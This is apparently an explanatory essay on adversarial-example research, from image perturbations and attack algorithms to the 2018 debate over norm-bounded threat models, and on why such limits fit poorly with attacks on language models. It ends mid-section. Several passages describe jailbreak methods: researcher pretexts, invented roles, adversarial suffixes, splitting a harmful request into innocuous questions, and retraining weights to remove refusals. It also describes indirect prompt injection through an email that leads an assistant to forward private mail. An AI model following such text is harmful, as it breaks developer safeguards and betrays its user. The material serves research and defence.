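# Was norm-bounded perturbation research the right abstraction for later attacks on AI models?

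## Small image perturbations and jailbreaks: the basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The idea is older than today's neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites work from 2004 on messages designed to evade the simple classifiers in spam filters. From 2013 on, most of the research dealt with images altered so slightly that a person sees the same picture but the classifier gives a different answer.

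Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but users soon found inputs that got an answer anyway. These inputs, called jailbreaks, are adversarial examples under the definition above, though most look nothing like small image perturbations.

### An image classifier, its loss and its gradient

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving its red, green and blue values. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. An image classifier combines them with its weights, which are numbers set during training, to compute a probability for each of its classes, such as "dog" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest probability.

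During training, the loss measures how wrong a model's answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. For a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.1 if the model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it assigns 0.01. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. It uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

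An attacker can apply the same method to the picture while keeping the weights fixed. The attacker uses the gradient to find whether slightly increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss. Changing the picture in the direction that raises the loss gradually lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer until a wrong one scores higher.

### The finding of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. Starting from a picture x that the classifier f labelled correctly, they looked for the smallest change r that would produce a wrong label l of their own choosing:

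minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

An exact solution is hard to compute, so they found an approximate one by using a standard optimisation routine to minimise the size of the change and the loss for the label l together.

The method worked on every sample the researchers tried, in all the networks they studied. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, they altered a set of pictures so that the network labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in an ordinary image file.

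Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The networks failed along particular directions rather than in general, and a search could find those directions, while random sampling almost never did.

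The altered pictures also transferred, meaning that an attack built on one model succeeded against another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Altered digits that always fooled one network fooled a network with a different architecture trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. Noise of similar size caused error rates between 2% and 3%. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the two figures rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused error rates below 3%. An attacker might therefore be able to fool a model without access to its internals.

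### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can compare attacks, and the field took its definitions from the Lp norms. For a list of changes v, the Lp norm is (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the versions in common use:

- L0 counts how many pixels have changed and ignores by how much. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)
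- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞, "L-infinity", is the largest change to any single value.

With a norm in hand, the standard problem of the field takes one line. Given a model with weights θ, a picture x and its correct label y, find the change δ that does the most damage within a limit ε (epsilon):

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

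Here L is the loss, and a δ that keeps within the limit is a norm-bounded perturbation. The researcher fixes the permitted size of the change and makes the loss as large as possible. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label and made the change as small as they could. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the fixed-size form at the centre of their work because it defines exactly what a defence has to achieve. If the loss stays low for every permitted δ, no permitted attack succeeds.

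The images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, are in colour and measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A common limit is L∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the L2 size of the perturbation is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, the largest possible within this limit. Turning a single pixel from black to white has almost the same L2 size, √3 or about 1.73, but it changes only three values and moves each across its full range, far beyond the L∞ limit.

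| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |

The L∞ limit permits the faint change across the whole picture but not the single white dot. An L2 limit of 1.74 permits both. The choice of norm therefore determines which attacks count, and Carlini and Wagner conceded that none of the three norms matches human perception perfectly.

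The problem only makes sense if the attacker's changes to an image are limited. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label. Swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog would also reveal little about a classifier. The limit stands in for the condition that the right answer has not changed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubted that real attackers observe any such limit.

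### Two algorithms for the standard problem

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who derived it from the hypothesis that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. It solves the L∞ version of the problem approximately, in a single step:

1. Run the picture x through the model and compute the loss for the correct label y.
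2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every input value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient, plus or minus.
4. Move every value by ε in the direction of its sign: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).
5. Clip any value that has left the valid range, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives as 0 to 255 for an ordinary 8-bit image.

The method keeps only the sign because the L∞ limit applies to each value separately. It can therefore change every value by the full amount, even where this raises the loss only slightly, without reducing how much the others can change. If the loss were linear in the input, the result would be the worst perturbation that the limit permits.

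A single step was often enough to change a classifier's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues did this to GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST they allowed a much larger ε of 0.25, and a simple classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong. A change of that size is plainly visible. They justified it by arguing that MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them easily.

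Real networks are not linear, and the gradient at the original picture becomes a poor guide a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
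4. Project the result back into the permitted region: any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the limit, and any value outside the valid range returns to it.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps. For a more thorough search, start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

(The name says "descent" although the loss climbs, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

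On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and used PGD steps of size 2. They attacked a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks generated against it during training. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. FGSM cut this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. The ranking of the attacks matters more than the exact figures, which date from 2017, because testing this defence with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

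They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their experiments did not rule out rare, much worse perturbations.

### What the attacker knows

Both algorithms need the model's weights to compute the gradient. An attack with full access to the weights and gradients is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which is all that customers of an online service can normally do. A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, so it covers the attacker's aim as well as their access. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

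In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot see the target trains a substitute model, attacks that with full access, and sends the resulting pictures to the target. How well this works depends on the substitute. Seven-step PGD reduced the hardened CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients. When Mądry and colleagues built the attack on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy trained only on unaltered pictures, it was 86.0%, barely below the network's accuracy without an attack.

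White-box access gives an attacker an additional useful option when the target is a language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that an attacker who holds the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Retraining an image classifier to make mistakes would be pointless, since anyone can make their own copy of a classifier inaccurate.

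### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. In this narrow sense, a language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it has a loss and a gradient like any other classifier. But while an attacker can change a pixel's colour value by 8/255, there is nothing between one token and another, so the attacker cannot simply take a small step along the gradient.

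After this training, a model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers change that. In instruction tuning, they train the model further on tasks with written instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training favours the kind they prefer. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It changes how the model responds but does not necessarily remove what the model has learned. Jailbreaks depend on this remaining knowledge, because an attack cannot extract instructions that the model is unable to produce.

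A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Early jailbreaks of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, required no mathematics. Carlini and colleagues describe users who claimed to be researchers studying the harms of language models and asked for help writing examples of what such a model should never say. This pretext is a semantic jailbreak, meaning that it works through the meaning of ordinary language. Other semantic jailbreaks use an invented role or a long conversation. Some jailbreaks instead rely on an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens, often unreadable, that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to the request.

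In prompt injection, as the term is commonly used, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. For example, a stranger might hide instructions in an email to someone whose virtual assistant reads and answers their messages. If the assistant follows the instructions and forwards private correspondence, it has acted against its own user. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also apply "prompt injection" to attacks by the user. The stranger's email may have to look harmless to get through, but a jailbreak doesn't need to be hidden from the user, because the user is the attacker.

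Successful attacks are harder to count for jailbreaks than for image perturbations. An image label is either right or wrong, but whether a paragraph counts as harmful depends on the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another language model. The attack success rate therefore depends on the judge too. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used one of the simplest possible rules, checking whether the output contained a given toxic word.

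Their paper treated jailbreaks as a continuation of the older research on adversarial examples, with harmful text in place of a wrong label. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote a much more pessimistic paper with Rando and colleagues, who argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, while the norm-bounded problem itself remains largely unsolved. By then, research on images had produced a distance limit, gradient search methods, several explanations of why the attacks work, rules for testing defences, public leaderboards and adversarial training. Which of these helped with jailbreaks, and which applied only to images?

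## The 2018 critique of small perturbations, and the replies

By mid-2018, researchers had published dozens of defences against norm-bounded perturbations, many of them presented as contributions to security. That July, Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers these defences would stop. They found well over fifty papers that followed what they called the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture, may change it by at most ε in some Lp norm, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five critics, had helped to set those rules in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. He disagreed with his co-authors on part of the argument, and the paper includes his dissent.

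Their case has five premises:

1. An input is adversarial because an attacker supplied it, whether or not it resembles some other input.
2. Anyone who claims that a defence improves security should name at least one real system whose attackers face the limits that the defence assumes.
3. No known attacker needs a change that people cannot detect.
4. Even if one did, an Lp norm would be a poor measure of what people can detect.
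5. Defences built for the standard rules leave a model open to other attacks, and many of them increase its errors on ordinary inputs.

The critics concluded that more robustness under the standard rules has no clear relationship to security unless the defender knows what constrains the attacker. The first two of their five premises set a standard of proof. They offered evidence for each of the other three, which are factual claims.

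### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by their action space, meaning the inputs an attacker can submit, and looked for a plausible case of each kind.

| Action space | What the attacker may do | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Pirates stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
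| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that a person would take for a real input | A television advertisement hides a command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that delivers a particular content or payload | Spammers send an advertisement as an image |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

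The cases differ in how realistic they are. Pirates and spammers were already active. Pirates cropped the picture or re-filmed a television screen, and their viewers put up with it because they wanted to see the match. Spammers designed their images from scratch, so there was no original picture to measure a distance from. For the stolen phone, the critics could point to people who said they had fooled the face recognition on Apple's iPhone X. The voice assistant was the weakest case, because it requires both a listener who would notice a suspicious sound and a device that doesn't confirm the command aloud.

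The critics looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to use indistinguishable perturbations, and found no compelling example. They accepted that a less visible attack can be useful, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who merely prefers to be discreet can make a larger change, or start from a different picture, when a tiny change fails.

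### The stop sign

Papers on defences often motivated their work with the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker who wants cars to crash could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another one. Even the best-known experiment with real stop signs used visible stickers.

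Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs, because signs blow over in the wind and some junctions never had one. A car that handles missing signs safely also has some protection against misreading a sign. The critics therefore doubted that a manufacturer should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but recognises ordinary stop signs less reliably.

They found similar shortcuts in other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate. A forger can alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum, but the payment will be reversed sooner if a bank clerk sees a different sum, so an ordinary forgery may work better. In each case, they asked whether someone with that goal would choose a norm-bounded perturbation over the alternatives.

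### Why a norm is a poor proxy for perception

Even if an attacker needed to escape notice, the Lp limit would still forbid many changes that people barely see. Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel.

If the left half of a 32 × 32 colour picture is black and the right half is white, moving the picture one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black. This changes 32 pixels, or 96 colour values, each from 1 to 0. The L∞ size of the change is therefore 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. Its L2 size is √96, or about 9.8, whereas the largest L2 size possible within that L∞ limit is 1.74.

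Raising the L∞ limit doesn't solve the problem, because ε would have to be 1 to permit this shift, and that would let an attacker replace the picture with any other. L2 has a similar weakness. The critics reproduced a set of images all at the same L2 distance from an original, although some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged.

### The test-set attack

The critics also proposed the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures, such as those in the test set on which researchers measure accuracy, and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable, because each made some errors on such pictures.

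The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, misclassified 12.7% of unaltered pictures, so an attacker who submitted random test pictures would need about eight attempts on average to find an error. Gilmer and colleagues listed eleven papers whose defences increased the error rate on ordinary test pictures, which made the models more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones.

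Members of the public had already done something similar. Users of Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that judged whether a photograph showed a hot dog, posted pictures that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They presumably had no expertise in machine learning, and they could see only the app's answers.

### Backgrounds and lines on MNIST

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness under the standard rules also protects against a less restricted attacker. They chose the best defence then available for MNIST, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that a person could still read the original digit. They counted every pixel within two steps of a bright one as part of the digit and let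 the attacker change all the others, and the defence was 0% robust to this attack.

A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the model's weights, design or training data, and took a median of 6 queries to cause an error.

The critics themselves called the background result unsurprising, since nobody had designed the defence for such large changes. The distance between the altered digits and the originals matters more, because an Lp limit wide enough to include the altered digits would also include pictures of other digits, for which the original label would be wrong. Researchers therefore could not reach this kind of robustness by gradually raising ε.

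### Four roles for the distance limit

The critique was aimed at papers that claimed to improve security. A distance limit can serve other purposes too, and each has its own test:

- A realistic threat model has to describe attackers who cannot exceed the limit or would choose not to.
- A necessary condition for robustness has to be one that no secure model could fail.
- A toy problem has to produce methods that also work on harder problems.
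- Basic science has to explain something about how models learn and make mistakes.

### Do real attackers stay within the limit?

A norm can be part of a realistic threat model if there is a practical reason for it. Gilmer and colleagues exempted an earlier study of spam filters from their criticism because it had justified its L0 limit realistically. They also accepted that a scenario that fits the standard rules might yet turn up.

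In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. Four of the six authors worked for companies (two at Norton, one at Meta and one at the security firm Robust Intelligence).

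They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found techniques known for decades.

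This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. A page that the detector confidently accepted as genuine would not appear among the pages it was uncertain about, and an incident database includes only attacks that somebody noticed. The researchers themselves said they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their other two case studies suggest why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers were meant to block attacks at scale, such as those that send many queries. The system also did not return its result immediately. An attacker therefore had to get past every layer with little feedback from any single model.

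The last case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack by counting queries, so they miss the time that people spend on it.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed supposedly real-world attacks in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), drawing mainly on a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Some would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

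The claim was still being made in 2026, at least about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade such a system. It also notes that outsiders cannot see the system's gradients or easily query it. However, it repeats the earlier finding without a new search for incidents. For security, the critics' third premise has held up well, although the evidence comes from a few kinds of system and cannot rule out undetected attacks.

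### A necessary condition for robustness

A more modest defence of the standard rules is that satisfying them is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be secure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the Lp limit this way in the preprint of their position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

The mathematics is short. Let N(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker may submit in place of x. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines the adversarial risk of a model f as the average, over pictures x with labels y, of the highest loss ℓ that the attacker can cause:

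L_N(f) = E [ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in N(x) ]

Suppose that S(x) contains only the pictures within ε of x, and that T(x) contains those pictures plus ones with shifts, new backgrounds or added lines. The maximum over a set is at least as large as the maximum over any part of it, so L_S(f) ≤ L_T(f). A model that does badly within the ε limit must therefore do at least as badly against an attacker who can use all of T(x). But a model can do well within the limit and still do badly against that attacker, as the MNIST tests showed.

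The inequality assumes that the attacker always finds the worst input. An attacker who can only guess may never find a tiny harmful perturbation but may find an ordinary error within a few attempts. The inequality also compares two attackers on the same model, while a defender has to choose between models. If adversarial training lowers a model's error under small perturbations but raises it on ordinary pictures, the model comes closer to meeting the necessary condition but becomes more vulnerable to the test-set attack. Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers should assume any increase in ordinary test error makes a system less secure.

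Goodfellow disagreed. He thought security depends on whether an attacker can find a model's errors easily, repeat them reliably and transfer them to other models, and depends little on how much of the space of possible inputs the model gets wrong. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which produces one point for a given picture and ε. Such points take up no volume in the space of possible inputs, yet an attacker can compute one in a single step, and it fools most undefended models. He added that a standard test set may not resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

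He therefore proposed weighing the two kinds of accuracy by how often attackers are present. Suppose that a defence costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, the defence pays off when

p > c / (c + g)

A defence that loses 5 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 45 on attacked ones would raise overall accuracy once attackers sent more than 10% of the inputs. The paper reproduced a similar calculation that Goodfellow and two other researchers had made for three image models. One defence was better than none only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. These results assume that attackers use one particular ten-step method within an L∞ limit. A stronger method would reduce the gain from defending and so raise the threshold.

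Both sides were willing to trade accuracy for robustness if the expected attacks justified it, but they disagreed about what to assume when the attacker is unknown. A model that must withstand every attack has to withstand perturbations within the distance limit. A defender who expects simple attacks and has other safeguards may have no reason to require this.

### A toy problem that was meant to generalise

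According to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant small perturbations in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would generalise to other problems. Goodfellow had never intended them as a description of real attackers.

A person has to check the labels of pictures beyond the distance limit, but pictures within it keep their original label, so a researcher can test a model on millions of new ones without asking anyone to label them. Even with this advantage, the toy problem proved hard to evaluate in practice. Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case efficiently, and by 2018 attacks had overturned the claims of 18 defences.

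Gilmer and colleagues also judged that the hope of generalisation had failed, because the best solutions trained a model directly against norm-bounded perturbations and the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other threat models. They suggested testing this systematically by withholding whole families of changes from training and using them only for evaluation.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built such a test for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They designed four new attacks and tested existing defences against a varied set of attacks that the defences had not been trained on. The defences provided little robustness. Kang and colleagues also concluded that the usual L∞ tests measured robustness too narrowly. This is the most direct evidence against the toy problem as its designers conceived it, though it concerns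 the defences of 2019.

### A contest without a distance limit

If the old toy problem was too narrow, researchers could try to design a better one. In September 2018, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with no limit on the size of a change. Goodfellow was among the organisers. A model had to say whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle, and it was allowed to abstain. The rules were as follows:

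1. Defenders publish their code and their trained models, so that attackers have full access.
2. Attackers submit any image at all: a photograph, a computer rendering or an edited picture.
3. Human judges look at the image. It counts only if they all agree that it clearly shows a bird or clearly shows a bicycle.
4. If the model confidently gives the other answer, the attacker has broken the defence.
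5. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize money, and successful attackers share the other half.

To stop a model from abstaining every time, the organisers required it to classify 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. They chose a task so simple that disputes about the right answer would be rare. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, explained that the contest needed judges because attackers could do more than make small changes to a labelled picture, so nobody could assume that the original label still applied. Judging took human effort, so the organisers planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team.

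Before opening the contest, they ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. One shifted and rotated pictures, and two others searched for small pixel changes, measured in L∞ and L2. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the accuracy of each model when it answers on 80% of the pictures:

| Task and model | Shifts and rotations | Small L∞ changes | Small L2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
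| Two MNIST digits, no defence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two MNIST digits, PGD adversarial training | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Bird or bicycle, no defence (trained on ImageNet) | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Bird or bicycle, TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Bird or bicycle, Qin and Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The MNIST rows seem to support the critics, since training against small perturbations gave no protection against shifts and rotations. But the trained model also failed most of the time against the L∞ attack, so its results are little evidence of what good adversarial training could achieve.

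The bird-or-bicycle results are more favourable to the older research. The undefended network coped with most shifts and rotations but almost always failed on the small pixel changes, so those were the harder part of the warm-up. The two best entries came from research on norm-bounded perturbations. One of them, TRADES, is a form of adversarial training, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes how its designers altered it for this task to handle spatial changes as well. The method worked here after they had adapted it to attacks they knew about. Brown and colleagues had warned that a fixed set of attacks would attract defences that worked only against those attacks. Only the full contest could have shown whether these two entries also worked against others.

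The unrestricted adversarial examples contest appears never to have opened. In a status note from April 2020, preserved by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the organisers wrote that they were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch. Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a record of the project updated in December 2025, still gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to its code. By contrast, the contest described in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), whose attackers looked for the smallest perturbation that would fool a model, completed both rounds and produced final results. The unrestricted contest needed a panel of judges to do what a distance limit does automatically, though one stalled project doesn't prove that such contests are unworkable.

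Rando and colleagues make the case for having used the toy problem anyway, because it was hard enough to drive progress and let everyone compare results. They observe that researchers have found no comparable limit for jailbreaks. They also warn that a field unable to solve a carefully defined problem has little hope of solving a vague one. Work on the toy problem produced training methods that others could adapt, but not the general solution Goodfellow had hoped for.

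### Basic science

Research on small perturbations began outside security. Szegedy and colleagues reported a surprising property of neural networks, and several later studies explored it without an attacker in mind. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to this work. They suggested that researchers present defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning, since an error is worth removing whoever finds it. Goodfellow added in a footnote that basic research into the shortcomings of deep networks might later help security too.

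Research of this kind should be judged by its explanations, so the absence of real attackers is no objection to it. For example, Gilmer and others had proved for an artificial dataset that if a model misclassifies even a tiny fraction of ordinary inputs, most inputs are close to one it misclassifies. They had not proved this for real photographs.

Rando and colleagues argue that later papers should declare whether they study a real vulnerability or try to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers should judge them accordingly. They think an attack on a real product can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely, but that scientific work needs a precise problem, which the Lp limit provided. Gilmer and colleagues had complained in 2018 that many papers claimed to be important for security while using rules that suited only basic science.

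### What the work may have displaced

Another objection is that the standard rules drew researchers away from more useful problems. Gilmer and colleagues came close to saying this. They warned against neglecting simple, likely attacks while studying attackers with full access to a model, and noted that changes that preserve an image's content remained largely unexplored.

There is reasonable evidence that research focused too heavily on small perturbations. The critics cited 70 papers as examples of work that treats robustness to restricted perturbations as security. In 2019, *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* still described attacks without a norm limit as relatively under-explored. In 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of research had stayed with the narrow Lp problem.

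Apruzzese and colleagues found a related imbalance in security research. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 studied attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort an attack requires.

These counts show where the effort went, but not whether the same people would otherwise have worked on realistic attacks, or whether they would have made more progress there. There are reasons to doubt both. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that measurable rules had attracted much of the research in the first place, and the contest designed to redirect it got no further than its warm-up. Work on spam and malware had also continued alongside the research on images. Despite their criticism, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that the findings of the papers they surveyed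 were still significant.

Raff and colleagues point out that existing defences are expensive for the organisations that use them and make models less accurate. They argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for a robust model, because other design choices can reduce the risk. Gilmer and colleagues had given examples of such choices in 2018. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone can check the depth and heat of a face as well as its picture.

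## Why no distance limit fits attacks on language models

In image research, the Lp limit restricted the attacker. It also kept the right answer fixed, so a program could score an attack without anyone looking at the picture. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, states the underlying assumption that a small enough change does not alter the input's true class.

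Researchers could also remove the limit to check their tests. An attacker who may change a picture without restriction can replace it with another one, so if a defence seemed to survive such an attacker, the test was probably faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, observe that this check does not carry over directly to language models. In early 2025, even attacks with no limit needed considerable manual effort to break these models.

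### When a small change alters the right answer

The assumption can fail for images too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that make people read a different digit. For each of 100 MNIST test images, their program searched slightly rotated and shifted pictures of other digits for the one closest to the original. It then used that picture to guide the change. A change succeeded if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. Within an L∞ limit of 0.3, the program's changes succeeded 21% of the time. At 0.4, the program's changes succeeded 37% of the time and changes made by hand 88%.

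These changes exposed a problem with a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output. The proof covered 87% of the test images at a limit of 0.4, but the model agreed with human labellers on only 12% of the images changed by hand within that limit. The model's answer stayed the same, as the proof guaranteed, but the changes had altered which answer was correct.

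These limits are about ten times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs, where the assumption is much safer. No better distance would remove the problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance which always matches human labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. The Lp norms were useful because they were an easy-to-compute approximation that held for small changes.

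### A refusal applies to every input

Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks lack even this approximation, because the rule that a model has to obey is of a different kind. For an image classifier f, the right answer depends on the input. For a language model M, the developers want certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input:

- Image classifier: f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε
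- Language model: M(p) is not in H for every input p

Here H is the set of harmful outputs. The rule for the classifier needs an original picture x to supply the label y. The rule for the language model includes no original input, so there is nothing to measure a distance from. An attacker usually begins with a plain request that the model refuses, but can reword it completely as long as the aim stays the same.

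In practice, evaluators still have to consider the input as well as the output. If a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output may be in H, but Rando and colleagues consider this a trivial attack that reveals no meaningful new weakness. A model that refuses everything obeys the rule perfectly but is useless, so developers also have to test whether a model answers ordinary requests well, and a good answer depends on the request.

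Some researchers think that a rule for every input, such as never explaining how to build explosives, should be easier to enforce than a classifier's rule, which requires the answer "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole and forbids it for pictures of cats. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Each answer might be acceptable by itself, which makes H hard to define as a list of forbidden outputs.

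### When an attacker needs stealth

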